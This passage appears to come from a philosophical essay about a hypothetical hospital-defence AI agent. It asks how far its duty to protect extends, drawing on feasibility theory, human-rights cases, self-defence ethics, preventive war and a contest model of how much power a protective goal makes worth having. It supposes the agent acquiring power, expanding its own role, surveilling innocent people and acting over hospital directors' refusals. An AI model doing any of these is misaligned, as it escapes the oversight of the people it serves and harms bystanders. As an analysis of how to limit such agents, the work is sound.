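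Nagel's defence won't limit an agent that has no projects of its own. A tireless program could do everything Singer's principle requires, and its duty would take over other people's lives: those of the suppliers whose networks it monitors, the directors who need its agreement before they reconnect a server, and eventually anyone whose computer a criminal might use. People usually raise the demandingness objection on behalf of the helper, but here the designer needs to limit the duty for the sake of everyone else.

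### Whether the duty includes becoming able

All the limits discussed so far apply to how an agent uses the abilities it already has. The director complained that the agent should have acquired more abilities.

An agent who can't yet protect someone may have a duty to become able to. A lifeguard who fails to save a drowning child, for example, can't excuse himself by saying he never learned to swim, because he ought to have learned. *Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert, 2017) develops this idea into a general theory, though its subject is how people can make societies more just. Gilabert separates hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, from soft ones, such as a country's political culture, which people can change over time. Hard constraints cancel a duty, but soft ones only make success less likely, and an agent facing them may have what Gilabert calls a dynamic duty to change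 the circumstances so that the goal comes within reach.

Such a duty calls for dynamic power, which is power over one's own future power. For example, an agent has dynamic power if it can do something today that will let it bring about an outcome next year. When workers won the vote, they did not yet have much power over their pay, but they had dynamic power because they could use the vote to press for minimum pay and safer workplaces, as they then did.

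The hospital agent ought to stop attacks on forty hospitals, but it can't do so at three of them because their equipment is old. This is a soft constraint, and the agent can ask for new equipment now, so the argument implies that it has a duty to ask.

Nearly every obstacle in the agent's way is soft, meaning that it could change. An internet provider that refuses to share its traffic might agree under enough persuasion, and the spending limit and the law on who may suspend a customer's server could change too. An agent that treats each of these obstacles as a shortfall in its ability to do its duty will always have another one to work on, and it will think of that work as an obligation.

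Gilabert doesn't draw that conclusion. He takes into account the moral harms of a transition, and notes that accepting a setback to make greater progress possible later can sacrifice some people's rights for other people's benefit. He adds in a footnote that a dynamic duty may also be a duty to make oneself less powerful, with the elimination of nuclear arsenals as a possible example.

Gilabert's case of Celeste is closer to that of the hospital agent. Celeste is the gifted leader of a political party, and at her best she would do more for justice than her likely successor, Delia. But she has held power for a long time, knows her own weaknesses, and justifiably fears that she is far more liable than Delia to become corrupt. Gilabert sees a reason for her to stay, because she can do better than Delia, and a reason for her to step down, because a responsible person takes her own likely failures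 into account. An agent deciding whether to acquire an ability should likewise ask how it would probably use the ability, and whether someone else would be safer with it.

The argument against acquiring power to protect others rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a foreign government is about to have a woman stoned to death and we can't stop it, we have no duty to stop it, though we may have a duty to publicise what is happening. Likewise, an agent that can't block an attack in time has no duty to block it, so it has no unmet duty that more power would help it fulfil. It should still warn the staff and tell the authority which hospitals it couldn't reach.

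This gives the designer a much safer agent, but "ought implies can" supports it less firmly than it seems to. The lifeguard had no duty to save the child on Saturday because he couldn't, but he could have taken lessons in the spring, so the principle doesn't remove his duty to learn. Gilabert notes that we can describe such cases either as gaining a new ability or as already being able to reach a distant end by taking the right steps first.

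To show that there was no duty to learn, the argument also needs the premise that a duty to protect doesn't carry with it a duty to acquire the means. Preda's point about missing steps gives that premise some support, since the child's interest in living doesn't by itself show which of the people on the beach should have taken lessons. Someone who can't help can also respond in ways other than gaining the ability. In another of Gilabert's examples, a man is too severely phobic to brush a spider away from a helpless friend, and he might do better to ask someone else. Similarly, the hospital agent could often call the hospital's own technician.

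Inability shouldn't be too easy an excuse either. Suppose a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck. Gilabert observes that nobody would say you are *able* to draw it, but you still have to pick a card. Similarly, if there is a small chance that the old equipment will accept the agent's command in time, the agent should send the command.

On a middle view, how much protection a person owes depends on their role. The lifeguard had to learn to swim, unlike the other people on the beach, because he took the job. The job also determines what else he has to learn. According to *Lifeguarding Standard of Care*, the American Red Cross and the United States Lifesaving Association advocate pre-season and in-service training specific to the facility where he will work, including the use of its rescue equipment. Nobody expects a lifeguard to learn to fly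 a rescue helicopter, or to buy the beach so that he can close it in bad weather, even though either might save lives.

This view also answers a question Waldron left open, which is who has which duty. In *The Duty to Protect*, Tan (2006) discusses military intervention against atrocities, where the usual complaint is that the duty is imperfect, meaning it doesn't fall on anyone in particular. Tan proposes that institutions assign the duty to a specific agent, which would make it definite. An institution that does this can also decide which abilities the agent needs to carry out the duty.

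The health authority could tell the agent that it must be able to block an address at any of the forty hospitals within five minutes, and to restore files from backup within a day. The agent would then have a duty to acquire and maintain those abilities. It would have to report the three hospitals where it couldn't meet the target, and the authority would have to decide whether to replace their equipment. The agent would have no duty to gain access to internet providers, whatever good that might do.

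The middle view is the most convincing of the three, but it has two weaknesses. A role can be badly defined, so that a known gap stays open for years because closing it is nobody's job. The more serious weakness is that this agent can sign agreements, and each time it takes on another hospital, it expands its own role and the list of abilities it must acquire. Roles therefore limit the duty to acquire abilities only if the agent can't expand its own role.

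### What two courts required of public protectors

Judges have had to decide how much protection a public body owes to one person. Their rulings concern the legal duties of states, so they don't settle what an AI agent morally owes anyone, but they give detailed examples of workable limits.

In *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered a family's claim that the police had failed to protect them from Paget-Lewis, a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Paget-Lewis photographed the boy, gave him presents and took his name. Somebody stole files from the school, sprayed graffiti nearby and repeatedly vandalised the Osmans' home. The school met the police five times in the spring of 1987. In December the police tried to arrest Paget-Lewis on suspicion of criminal damage, but he disappeared. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father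 dead and wounded Ahmet.

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. The Court held that a state must do more than refrain from unlawful killing. It must have effective criminal law, backed by machinery for enforcing it, and in some circumstances its authorities must act to protect a particular person from a criminal. They breach that duty if two conditions hold:

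1. They knew, or "ought to have known", that somebody's crimes posed a real and immediate risk to the life of one or more identified people.
2. They did not take steps "within the scope of their powers" that could reasonably have been expected to prevent the harm.

The Court said that the duty must not place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, and that the police must respect the legal guarantees that restrain them. It also rejected the British government's proposal that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count as a breach.

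The family lost because the Court found no decisive stage at which the police knew or should have known that the Osmans' lives were at real and immediate risk. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, and nothing tied him to the vandalism. The Court would not criticise the police for giving weight to the presumption of innocence, or for not using powers of arrest and search when they reasonably believed they lacked the suspicion those powers required.

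Under a similar test, the hospital agent did what it owed on the night of the attacks. It knew of an immediate threat to five identified hospitals and used the controls it had. The dental server was outside its powers, and the test doesn't require a protector to widen them. If the agent had seen a gang's login on the Friday and ignored it, it would have failed the test.

An agent could still take "ought to have known" as a reason for more surveillance, since a protector that sees everything can't miss a warning. The Court guarded against this by judging the police on what they knew at the time. It also separated the state's duty to set up the machinery of enforcement from the officers' duty to use it within the powers they have. This matches the middle view, with the health authority in place of the state.

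A test this restrained leaves some people without protection. Briggs (2022), in *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?*, finds that European and British judges have been persistently inconsistent in applying the duty. They repeatedly defend the right to life as fundamental, yet subject claims to what Briggs calls a "restrictive triage" that undermines the duty in practice.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Joshua DeShaney lived with his father in Wisconsin, and the county first heard in 1982 that the father might be beating him. In January 1983 a court placed Joshua in a hospital's temporary custody, but a county team found too little evidence to keep him from his father, so he went home. A caseworker visited monthly, recorded suspicious injuries and did nothing more. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, then four, so badly that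 he fell into a coma and suffered severe brain damage.

The Court held, by six votes to three, that the county had not violated the Constitution. The Due Process Clause, which forbids a state to deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process of law, is phrased as "a limitation on the State's power to act" and doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. The Court recognised a duty to protect people whom the state holds in custody, such as prisoners. That duty arises because the state has restricted the person's freedom to act for themselves, not because it knows that the person is in danger or has promised to help. Joshua was in his father's custody, and the state had neither created the danger nor made him more vulnerable to it.

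The Court acknowledged that the county might have acquired a duty under Wisconsin negligence law by undertaking to protect Joshua. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority should have looked first at what Wisconsin had done, by setting up a programme for children like Joshua, and only then at what it had failed to do.

By the majority's reasoning about custody, a protector owes more to those it has made less able to protect themselves. In the earlier example, the hospitals could no longer manage without the agent after ten years, so it would owe them far more than it did at the start. To meet that larger duty it would need more power, which might make them even more dependent. An authority can break this cycle early by requiring each hospital to keep enough staff and access to run its own defences.

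The Court also had some sympathy for the officials. It noted that if they had taken Joshua from his father too soon, they would probably have been accused, under the same clause, of improperly intruding on the family. The hospital agent has the same problem whenever it sees a suspicious machine. If it waits for proof, the files may be gone, but if it disconnects the machine on a hunch, it may shut down a ward that nobody was attacking.

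## Deciding when force may be used for others, and how early

Most of the hospital agent's controls act on the hospitals' own machines. After a bad year, the health authority might consider letting the agent also disable the computers that criminals attack from. This would be third-party defence, the use of force against an attacker to protect someone else. The authority would have to decide whom the agent may act against, how much damage it may do, and how early it may act. How early it may act has the greatest effect on how powerful it needs to be.

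Philosophers have discussed these questions mostly through cases of killing, but their distinctions also apply to smaller harms, such as losing a laptop.

### Liability, necessity and proportionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common ways to justify harming someone who hasn't agreed to it. One is that the person is liable, meaning that through their own conduct they have lost the right not to be harmed in a given way. If a man attacks you out of jealousy and you hurt him to save your life, he has no grounds for complaint or compensation, and he may not fight back. The other justification is that the harm is the lesser evil. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one workman harms a person who still has that right. The good therefore has to be much greater than the harm, and many people think the diverter owes the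 workman compensation.

Suppose Dale, a member of a ransomware gang, is about to use his laptop to lock a hospital's files, and the agent has a new tool that can permanently disable the laptop. Dale is morally liable to lose the laptop, but disabling it is justified only if it meets two further conditions.

Necessity rules out force when a less harmful option would do. If the agent can stop Dale by blocking his address at the firewall, it may not disable his laptop. But if the block has a 10 per cent chance of working and disabling the laptop has a 90 per cent chance, the agent may disable the laptop. If the block has a 70 per cent chance, the agent should perhaps use it and accept the extra risk of failure. Who gets hurt also matters. The philosopher McMahan thinks a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than choose a less harmful option that injures an innocent bystander.

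Proportionality requires that the harm not be excessive for the good it achieves. If you can only stop a slap by killing the attacker, you have to put up with the slap. McMahan divides this condition in two. Narrow proportionality limits what a defender may do to someone who is liable. The agent may ruin Dale's laptop, but it may not make the battery overheat and set fire to his bedroom. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who aren't liable, and is much stricter.

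The dental practice whose server the five criminals used is a bystander of this kind. The agent could already save two of the five hospitals without wiping the server, so destroying the practice's files would have saved only three more. It is hard to say whether saving three more justifies that loss. The agent would also have had to check for less harmful options, such as copying the files first.

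Narrow proportionality may not limit how many attackers a protector can harm, which matters when the protector is large. Frances Kamm argues that we should compare the wrong a victim faces with the harm to each attacker separately. If each harm is acceptable on its own, so is the total, even if a thousand attackers suffer to save one victim. Many people think there must be some limit on the number, but philosophers haven't agreed on how to justify one. Kamm's approach would allow the agent to disable ten thousand criminals' computers to save one small clinic.

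### Who is liable?

Dale is an easy case. The accounts of liability differ over people who threaten others without meaning to.

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that causing a threat was enough to lose the right not to be killed. In an example from Nozick, the wind blows someone down a well, and they will crush the person trapped at the bottom unless that person vaporises them with a ray gun. Thomson held that the falling person has no right to kill the one below, will violate that person's right by landing on them, and so lacks a right not to be killed. This stretches the idea that people lose rights through their conduct, since the falling person hasn't done anything. Critics object that, on this view, a falling stone would violate rights too, though Thomson could limit the view to moral agents. Helen Frowe raises the harder problem that someone who maliciously blocks your escape from a fire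 seems liable to defensive force, so if agency doesn't matter, someone who blocks it innocently must be liable too. Thomson rejected that conclusion.

McMahan argues that people are liable to defensive force only if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. A careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control and threatens a pedestrian is liable, because she chose to drive knowing the risk. If someone must be harmed, it is fairer for the harm to fall on the person who took the risk. A man whose phone call will set off a bomb isn't liable if he had no reason to suspect that a terrorist had rigged his phone. Critics reply that the driver and the caller differ only in degree, and that the pedestrian also took a small risk by walking near a road.

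Jonathan Quong adds that a threatener is liable only if their act treats the victim as lacking a right that the victim has. Suppose a homeowner aims a shotgun at a stranded motorist because he looks exactly like an escaped murderer. She is liable because her act would be acceptable only if he had lost his right to life. A careful driver who endangers someone isn't liable, because nobody has a right that others not drive prudently. David Clark objects that this condition is too narrow, because a mistake about whether an act endangers anyone can also make a person liable.

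Applied to people who threaten a hospital's network, the three accounts give these results:

| Who threatens the hospital | Thomson | McMahan | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal launching an attack | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| A technician who reasonably but wrongly thinks the hospital is attacking his firm, and is about to knock it offline | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| A researcher running a careful scan, of a useful kind that very rarely crashes old equipment, which is about to crash the hospital's | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
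| A receptionist about to send a routine file that, unknown to her, carries malware | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Frowe's own contribution concerns which harms a liable person is liable to suffer. Suppose a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, and the victim has a parachute. McMahan thinks the gunman isn't liable to be shot, because shooting him is unnecessary. On the account Frowe calls "proportionate means", he is liable, although shooting him may still be wrong for other reasons. Frowe explains that defensive force must be a way of averting a threat, but need not be the least harmful way. On Quong's third view, even a guilty attacker keeps a humanitarian right not to be seriously harmed when others can easily avoid harming him. On all three views, the agent may not disable Dale's laptop if the firewall would have stopped him. It also has no defensive reason to destroy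 the laptop afterwards, when doing so can no longer save any files.

For a designer, these accounts also differ in how much the agent has to know. Thomson's is the easiest to apply, since network logs can often show where a threat comes from, but it makes the most people liable. McMahan's and Quong's protect the receptionist, but the agent can't tell from her traffic what she knew. It could investigate her, which requires more access, or presume she is innocent. Presuming innocence leaves potential victims somewhat less protected, but it doesn't require the agent to read her messages.

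### Whose permission the defender uses

If Dale is liable to lose his laptop, it may not matter who disables it. Thomson thought an attacker's loss of his right is an "entirely impersonal" fact, so any suitably placed person may act on it. On this view, the agent may do whatever the hospital could do for itself.

A third party can less easily take on a victim's permission to use force when the person harmed isn't liable. Quong and others hold that people may give their own lives extra weight, and that this can justify the person at the bottom of the well in killing the one who is falling. The family of the person at the bottom might be allowed to do it too, but a stranger has no such reason to prefer one innocent person to another. A hospital might therefore be allowed to crash the receptionist's computer to save its own records when the agent is not. Critics ask why this partiality wouldn't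 also permit someone to eat a baby to avoid starving, and its defenders add principles to rule this out. Philosophers disagree about whether a victim can transfer a permission based on partiality to a representative. In any case, a public agent that serves a whole region would have a weak claim to favour one resident over another.

A hospital might also refuse help, perhaps because its director fears retaliation or is negotiating with the gang. Several philosophers think a valid refusal removes a defender's permission to use force, but for different reasons. Cécile Fabre holds that the right to use force belongs first to the victim, who has to transfer it to a defender. Clark holds that a victim who refuses gives the attacker back his right not to be harmed. Jonathan Parry argues that nobody may justify harm by citing a benefit that the beneficiary has turned down.

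Under Parry's version, an agent deciding whether to use force for a group must leave out the benefits to those who refuse and ask whether the remaining benefits justify the harm. If a man is beating his five adult children and four of them refuse help, a neighbour may still use force for the fifth, since saving one would be reason enough. But if destroying an innocent firm's files would be proportionate only if it saved five hospitals, the agent may not destroy them when even one of the five refuses. The main objection to the rule is that it lets one hospital veto the rescue of the other four.

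Other philosophers deny that victims have this much control. Wrongdoing might be bad in itself, or bad for the wrongdoer, which would give a third party a reason to stop it whatever the victim wants. An agent told to minimise ransomware attacks has a similar reason, so a hospital director's refusal is an obstacle to its goal, and it has a reason to become able to act over the hospital's objections. An agent told to protect the hospitals that want protection has no such reason, and would stop when a director asked it to.

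### When defence is a duty

People may usually choose not to defend themselves, but they may have a duty to defend others when the burden on them is reasonable. The case for this duty is strongest when the victims are innocent and their attackers culpable, as in Fabre's work on the subject. Frowe argues that people can also have a duty to inflict a lesser harm to prevent a greater one. In her view, a bystander who can justifiably turn the trolley at no risk to herself must do so, like anyone else who could easily save lives. Most philosophers who have considered the question think the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to.

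On Frowe's view, an agent that runs no risk of its own would have to sacrifice an innocent firm's server every time that was the lesser evil. The firm would also have little right to resist. Frowe thinks the workman on the side track may not even jam the switch harmlessly, because morality can't require someone to turn the trolley and also permit the workman to prevent it. McMahan would let him jam the switch, but not kill the person operating it. By Frowe's reasoning, a dentist who sees the agent coming may not cut his connection to keep it out. An agent that accepted this would have a reason to seek the power to overcome innocent people who resist, as well as criminals. The authority can avoid the problem by allowing force against attackers without requiring it, and forbidding it against anyone else.

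### Defenders that aren't people

All these accounts assume that the defender is a person. The philosopher Linda Eggert argues that artificial agents fit badly into a framework built on the rights and duties of persons. On the usual view, violating someone's right means breaching a duty owed to them. But the machines Eggert considers, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, can act somewhat independently of people yet have no duties in the ordinary sense. If the hospital agent mistakes a nurse's laptop for Dale's and destroys it, the nurse has a complaint, but it is unclear who breached a duty.

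Often a designer or an official did. For cases where the machine acted too independently for that, Eggert considers three replies and finds each unsatisfying:

- The nurse had bad luck, as if lightning had struck the laptop. This ignores her right not to have it destroyed.
- The agent violated her right without being a moral agent, as Thomson's view would allow. It is hard to combine this with the belief that only responsible agents have duties.
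- Designers can program the agent to behave as if it had duties. The agent would then follow the rules without understanding why they matter or caring about getting a hard case right.

Eggert also doubts that machines should have the same permissions as people. A frightened soldier who shoots the wrong person may have an excuse, but nothing similar applies to a weapon. A driver may put her own life first, but a state setting rules for self-driving cars must value its citizens' lives equally. Machines may therefore need stricter rules than people. Eggert suggests basing these rules on the rights of potential victims. A rule never to kill civilians, for example, doesn't depend on what the machine intends.

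An agent built on a current language model can set out the moral considerations in a situation, which a self-driving car can't. People disagree about whether the agent understands them. Some of the argument for stricter rules holds either way, because the hospital agent has no life of its own to defend and acts for a public body. The authority can also replace the nurse's laptop without settling that question, since, as Eggert notes, someone can owe compensation without being to blame.

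### From an attack in progress to one that is only expected

McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, distinguishes three kinds of force by their timing. Defensive force is used against an attack in progress, pre-emptive force against an imminent attack, and preventive force against a threat that is expected but not yet imminent.

The best-known standard of imminence comes from the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837 American sympathisers were using the steamboat *Caroline* to supply rebels in Canada. On the night of 29 December a Canadian force crossed the border, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces did "nothing unreasonable or excessive",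 as printed in the Squire Law Library's *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017). According to Lawfare, the British envoy accepted the standard, and the two sides agreed to disagree about the facts.

Webster's wording gives odd results for software. A program can compare many options in a second, so on a literal reading it nearly always has a moment for deliberation and must wait until the files are about to lock. But at the three hospitals with old equipment, blocking an attack takes an hour, so the agent has no time left to deliberate once an attack is an hour away. How early a protector must act therefore depends on its tools, and faster equipment inside the hospitals would let the agent wait longer.

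In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, Lee finds imminence too vague a standard and doubts that nearness in time matters morally in itself. He prefers the lawyer Yoram Dinstein's idea of an "incipient" attack, in which the attacker has apparently committed itself irreversibly. This explains why a defender may strike before the first blow lands, but may not strike merely because it expects trouble.

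Michael Walzer proposed a looser test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). A state may strike first if its opponent clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing in a way that makes the intention dangerous, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. Suppose on Thursday a gang names a hospital as its next target and buys a stolen password for it, and the hospital's backups will be offline all weekend. Under Walzer's test, the agent might be justified in disabling the gang's machines on Friday, but under Webster's it would have to wait. Under either test, the agent should first ask the hospital to change the password.

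Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that what matters is how certain an attack is rather than how soon it would come. Vergara compares a state that has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked in three days with one that has a 95 per cent chance of being attacked in ten years. In both cases, the state can repel the attack only by striking immediately. Vergara thinks force seems wrong in the first case and justified in the second, although the first threat is much closer.

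The second case assumes that nothing the state does over ten years could help, which is rarely true. Lee points out that when an attack lies in the indefinite future, defenders can always try something else, such as negotiation or stronger deterrence. In ten years, a hospital could replace every machine it owns. So time does matter, if only because it gives defenders more options and attackers a chance to change their minds.

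### Preventive war

McMahan begins his discussion of preventive war with a reason to allow it. All defence is preventive in a sense, because nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. An attack in progress is strong evidence of further harm, but other evidence can be just as strong. Suppose you have an illness that will paralyse you in a week, and an enemy plans to kill you while you can't move. You have read the plan in his diary, the police think you are delusional, and only one hospital can keep you alive. If you have no other option, it seems permissible to kill him first.

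Besides strong evidence, McMahan requires that the target has done something that makes him liable to defensive force. The diarist is liable because he has taken the first steps of a plan to kill you. A country can become liable in a similar way through a lesser wrong that also makes a later attack more likely. McMahan compares this to a violent husband who threatens to kill his wife and holds her captive for the two days before he leaves on military duty. Two days' captivity alone wouldn't justify killing him, but it makes him liable to defensive force, and together with the threat to her life it can make killing him proportionate. The earlier wrong has to be connected to the danger, so cheating on his taxes, for example, wouldn't count.

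Most of the soldiers a preventive war would kill have done nothing comparable, and some would have left the army before any attack. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but is very rarely justifiable in practice. He also expects states to misuse any permission to wage it, since most citizens believe that the threats they face are unjust and the ones they pose are just.

In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban judges a doctrine by the results of adopting it as a general rule. He contrasts a general permission for preventive war with a limited one that covers only rogue states. The danger must come from the target's deliberate actions. A threat to another country's rising standard of living doesn't qualify, because a doctrine that wide would justify too many wars. Shue (2005) criticises even the limited version, and reads Luban as largely defending the policy of the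 Bush administration, which invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

Lee opposes preventive war altogether, partly because of its effects on third countries. Each such war sets a precedent and gives later aggressors a pretext. It also weakens deterrence, because a country that holds back can no longer expect others to leave it alone. Rivals may then attack each other out of fear of a surprise attack. The same could happen between protective agents. If two regions' agents were each allowed to disable a system that looked likely to attack, each would have reason to fear the other's new tools.

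### Permission with accountability

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, would allow preventive force under rules that hold states to account. The proposal works in stages:

1. A state that wants to act enters into a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to a later review.
3. After the action, an impartial body checks whether the state's claims were accurate and its force proportionate.
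4. The body's findings can lead to sanctions against the state that acted, or against states that wrongly opposed the action.
5. If the Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own reviews.

The penalties on both sides are meant to discourage states from exaggerating threats without rewarding those that ignore real ones. Buchanan and Keohane accept that delay can make a threat harder to avert, as it did for Britain and France, which had better evidence against Germany in 1939 than in 1936. They suggest that a powerful state could place assets in escrow before it acts, to stop it from refusing to pay compensation later.

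Lee doubts that procedures can do enough. Rules against force work best when they draw a bright line, such as "never strike first". A rule that allows some first strikes depends on judgments that are controversial and easily biased, whoever makes them.

Parts of the scheme would suit the hospital agent. Before acting, it could file its evidence in a form it can't change later, and reviewers could compare its forecasts with what happened. The sanctions are harder to copy. A fine would have no effect on a program, so the penalty would have to fall on the health authority or take away the agent's permission. There is also a problem common to all prevention: if the agent disables a suspect's computer and no attack follows, reviewers may not be able to tell whether it stopped one.

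### People who haven't done anything yet

Preventive detention raises the same issue for individuals. McMahan imagines a rare combination of genes whose carriers have a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming serial killers, even after the best treatment. Doctors find it in a five-year-old who torments animals but has committed no crime. Many people would reluctantly agree to keep him away from others for life.

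McMahan thinks locking up the child to protect others would be quarantine, not punishment. The child has done nothing to lose his rights, so confining him wrongs him even if the need to protect others outweighs that wrong. Those who confine him would owe him compensation and as normal and happy a life as possible. McMahan (2007), in *Tanner Lecture Commentary*, concedes that some evidence could predict crimes better than a single past offence does, so detention based on it might be less likely to prove unnecessary. But punishing someone who has committed no crime would still be unjust.

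Quarantine is a useful model for much of what the hospital agent already does. When the agent disconnects a doctor's infected laptop, the doctor has usually done nothing wrong, so it should use the mildest measure that works and she should get a replacement for the day. The agent would be going further if it suspended the internet accounts of people outside the hospitals because they resemble future criminals. Even a very accurate detector would mostly identify people who would not go on to commit crimes.

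Suppose 100,000 people fit a loose profile, and 1 in 1,000 of them will attack a hospital. A detector catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

- Of the 100 future attackers, it flags 99.
- Of the 99,900 others, it flags 999.
- So it flags 1,098 people, of whom 99, or about 9 per cent, are real attackers.

McMahan's example avoids this problem by stipulating that more than 99 per cent of the people with the genes will kill. A test that catches 99 per cent of killers could still flag mostly innocent people, because when attackers are rare, a small error rate among the innocent produces more false alarms than there are attackers.

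Whether 9 per cent is enough depends on the action. It is enough to justify asking a hospital to check its backups, but if the agent suspends the accounts of everyone flagged, about ten innocent people lose theirs for each attacker who does. To reach the 95 per cent certainty of Vergara's second case, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 innocent person in 19,000. A second test, just as accurate and with independent errors, would raise the share of real attackers among people flagged by both to about 91 per cent. But independent errors are hard to get, because a student of computer security who reads criminal forums and downloads attack tools may well be flagged by both tests.

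### The power that early action needs

To stop an attack in progress, the agent needs to see a hospital's own traffic and control its firewall. To act on preparations, it also needs access to criminal forums, and perhaps to suppliers' networks, so that it can see the gang buy the password. To act before any preparation, it has to learn the intentions of people who have done nothing, and most of the people it watches will be innocent.

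Watching more people with the same detector would still produce mostly false alarms. If the agent monitored ten million people, of whom only 100 were future attackers, it would flag about 100,000, and only about 1 in 1,000 of those would be an attacker. To reduce false alarms, it would have to know more about each person, which gives it a respectable reason for deeper surveillance that might include reading their messages or checking their purchases.

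Early action also requires superior strength. As Lee describes it, a state usually launches a preventive war because it has a military advantage now and expects to lose it. An agent that reasons this way has to keep its advantage, and it will tend to see other people's growing abilities as threats. It also needs enough control to make its measures last. In the example, suspending all 1,098 people to stop the 99 attackers means suspending 999 who have done nothing wrong. Many of them will complain, sue or find another way online, so the agent has to be able to withstand resistance from them as well as from the attackers.

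An agent that waits for an attack also needs power, mainly fast controls and good backups inside the hospitals, but the hospitals can own these and switch them off. The agent will sometimes lose files that earlier action would have saved, though a tested backup can limit the harm to a day's delay.

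## Estimating how much power a protective goal makes worth having

An agent that acts early needs more power than one that waits for an attack. A small model can give a rough idea of how much power each would want, and can show which changes to a goal would make an agent want ten times as much and which would hardly matter. The model's numbers are invented, so it can't predict how large the hospital agent would become. It covers only the power that would serve the protective goal, and leaves aside general arguments that agents of all kinds seek power.

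### A contest between a protector and an offender

The model uses five symbols:

- *p* is the protector's power.
- *q* is the power of the strongest offender. The model assumes that every attack comes from an offender this strong, which is pessimistic.
- *N* is the number of violations that offenders threaten over some period, such as ten years.
- *v* is the value of stopping one violation.
- *c* is what the protector pays for each unit of power.

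The protector stops any given violation with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), as in a raffle. If the protector has 16 tickets and the offender has 4, the protector wins 80 per cent of the time. Economists use contests of this kind to model advertising, sport and lobbying, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe the general version, which adds an exponent, as the most commonly used. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, derives it in one way by assuming that each unit of effort gives one random draw and the best draw wins. This reasonably describes two sides searching a hospital's software for flaws, where each extra machine adds another chance of a good find.

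The protector gains *Nvp*/(*p* + *q*) and pays *cp*. Each small addition to its power brings in *Nvq*/(*p* + *q*)² per unit, and more power is worth buying until that figure falls to *c*. The best amount is therefore

*p* = √(*Nvq*/*c*) − *q*,

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose there are 100 threatened violations, *v* and *c* are both 1, and *q* is 4. The best *p* is √400 − 4 = 16. The sixteenth unit stops about 1.05 more violations at the cost of one, while a seventeenth would stop only 0.95.

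The table keeps *v* at 1 and *q* at 4.

| The protector's situation | *N* | *c* | Best *p* | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow protective goal | 100 | 1 | 16 | 80% |
| Wide protective goal | 10,000 | 1 | 196 | 98% |
| Narrow goal, with constraints that rule out cheap means | 100 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| No goal except to commit no violations itself | – | 1 | 0 | – |

Widening the goal from 100 threats to 10,000 makes about twelve times as much power worth having. Most of that power only raises the share of threats prevented from 80 to 98 per cent, but with 10,000 threats that prevents 1,800 more violations. Restricting jurisdiction can therefore limit how much power is worth having, because it keeps the number of threats, *N*, small.

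This result assumes that each unit of power works against every threat at once, as software that recognises malware does and a technician who guards a single site does not. With these numbers, a unit that worked against only one threat would prevent a fifth of a violation, but acquiring it would be as bad as a whole violation, so it wouldn't be worth having. Power is worth having here because the protector can reuse it, which is much easier for a program than for a guard.

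Constraints reduce how much power is worth having, but they don't remove the reason to want it. An agent that may not steal passwords or computing time has to rent machines and negotiate for access. If that makes power four times as expensive, the best amount falls from 16 units to 6. The agent would want none only if the price rose 25-fold. A wider goal can cancel this reduction. With 400 threats instead of 100, the agent wants 16 units again, even at four times the original price.

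If acquiring power takes almost no resources, there is hardly any limit on how much is worth having. When each unit takes a hundredth of the original resources, the narrow goal makes 196 units worthwhile, as many as the wide goal did. When each takes a ten-thousandth, the figure is 1,996. Another unit always helps a little because the chance of success never quite reaches 100 per cent, so the agent's only reason to stop is the resources another unit would take. If an agent can copy itself using few resources, its designer can't rely on that resource use to keep it small.

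### When the offender grows stronger

If the offender's power *q* grows from 4 while *N* stays at 100 and *c* at 1, the protector at first wants more power too, up to a peak of 25 units when *q* is also 25. Beyond that it wants less, and when *q* reaches 100 it wants none, because even the first unit would stop less than one violation. The protector wants 16 units both when *q* is 4 and when *q* is 64, but in the second case it stops only 20 per cent of violations. A contestant tries hardest against an equal, when its chance of winning is one half, and Kirkegaard calls this hump-shaped response an iconic image in contest theory.

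The idea that a protector would give up against a much stronger enemy depends on which function is used to model the contest. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that in standard raffle-type contests, extra effort by the leader always makes the trailing side's effort less effective. They study an alternative in which the leader's extra effort can make the trailing side's effort more effective.

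Success could also depend on the difference between the two sides' power instead of their ratio, a comparison Hirshleifer explored in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. In a simple version, the chance of stopping a violation is 1/(1 + e<sup>*q*−*p*</sup>). With *q* at 4, the protector wants about 8.6 units for 100 threats and 13.2 for 10,000, so widening the goal matters much less than it does in the ratio model. But as the offender grows, a protector facing 100 threats stays about 4.6 units ahead of it. The protector gives up only when *q* reaches about 94, and just before that it wants about 99 units.

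Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions. Under both, more power is worth having when the goal is wider and less when the means are costlier, but the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

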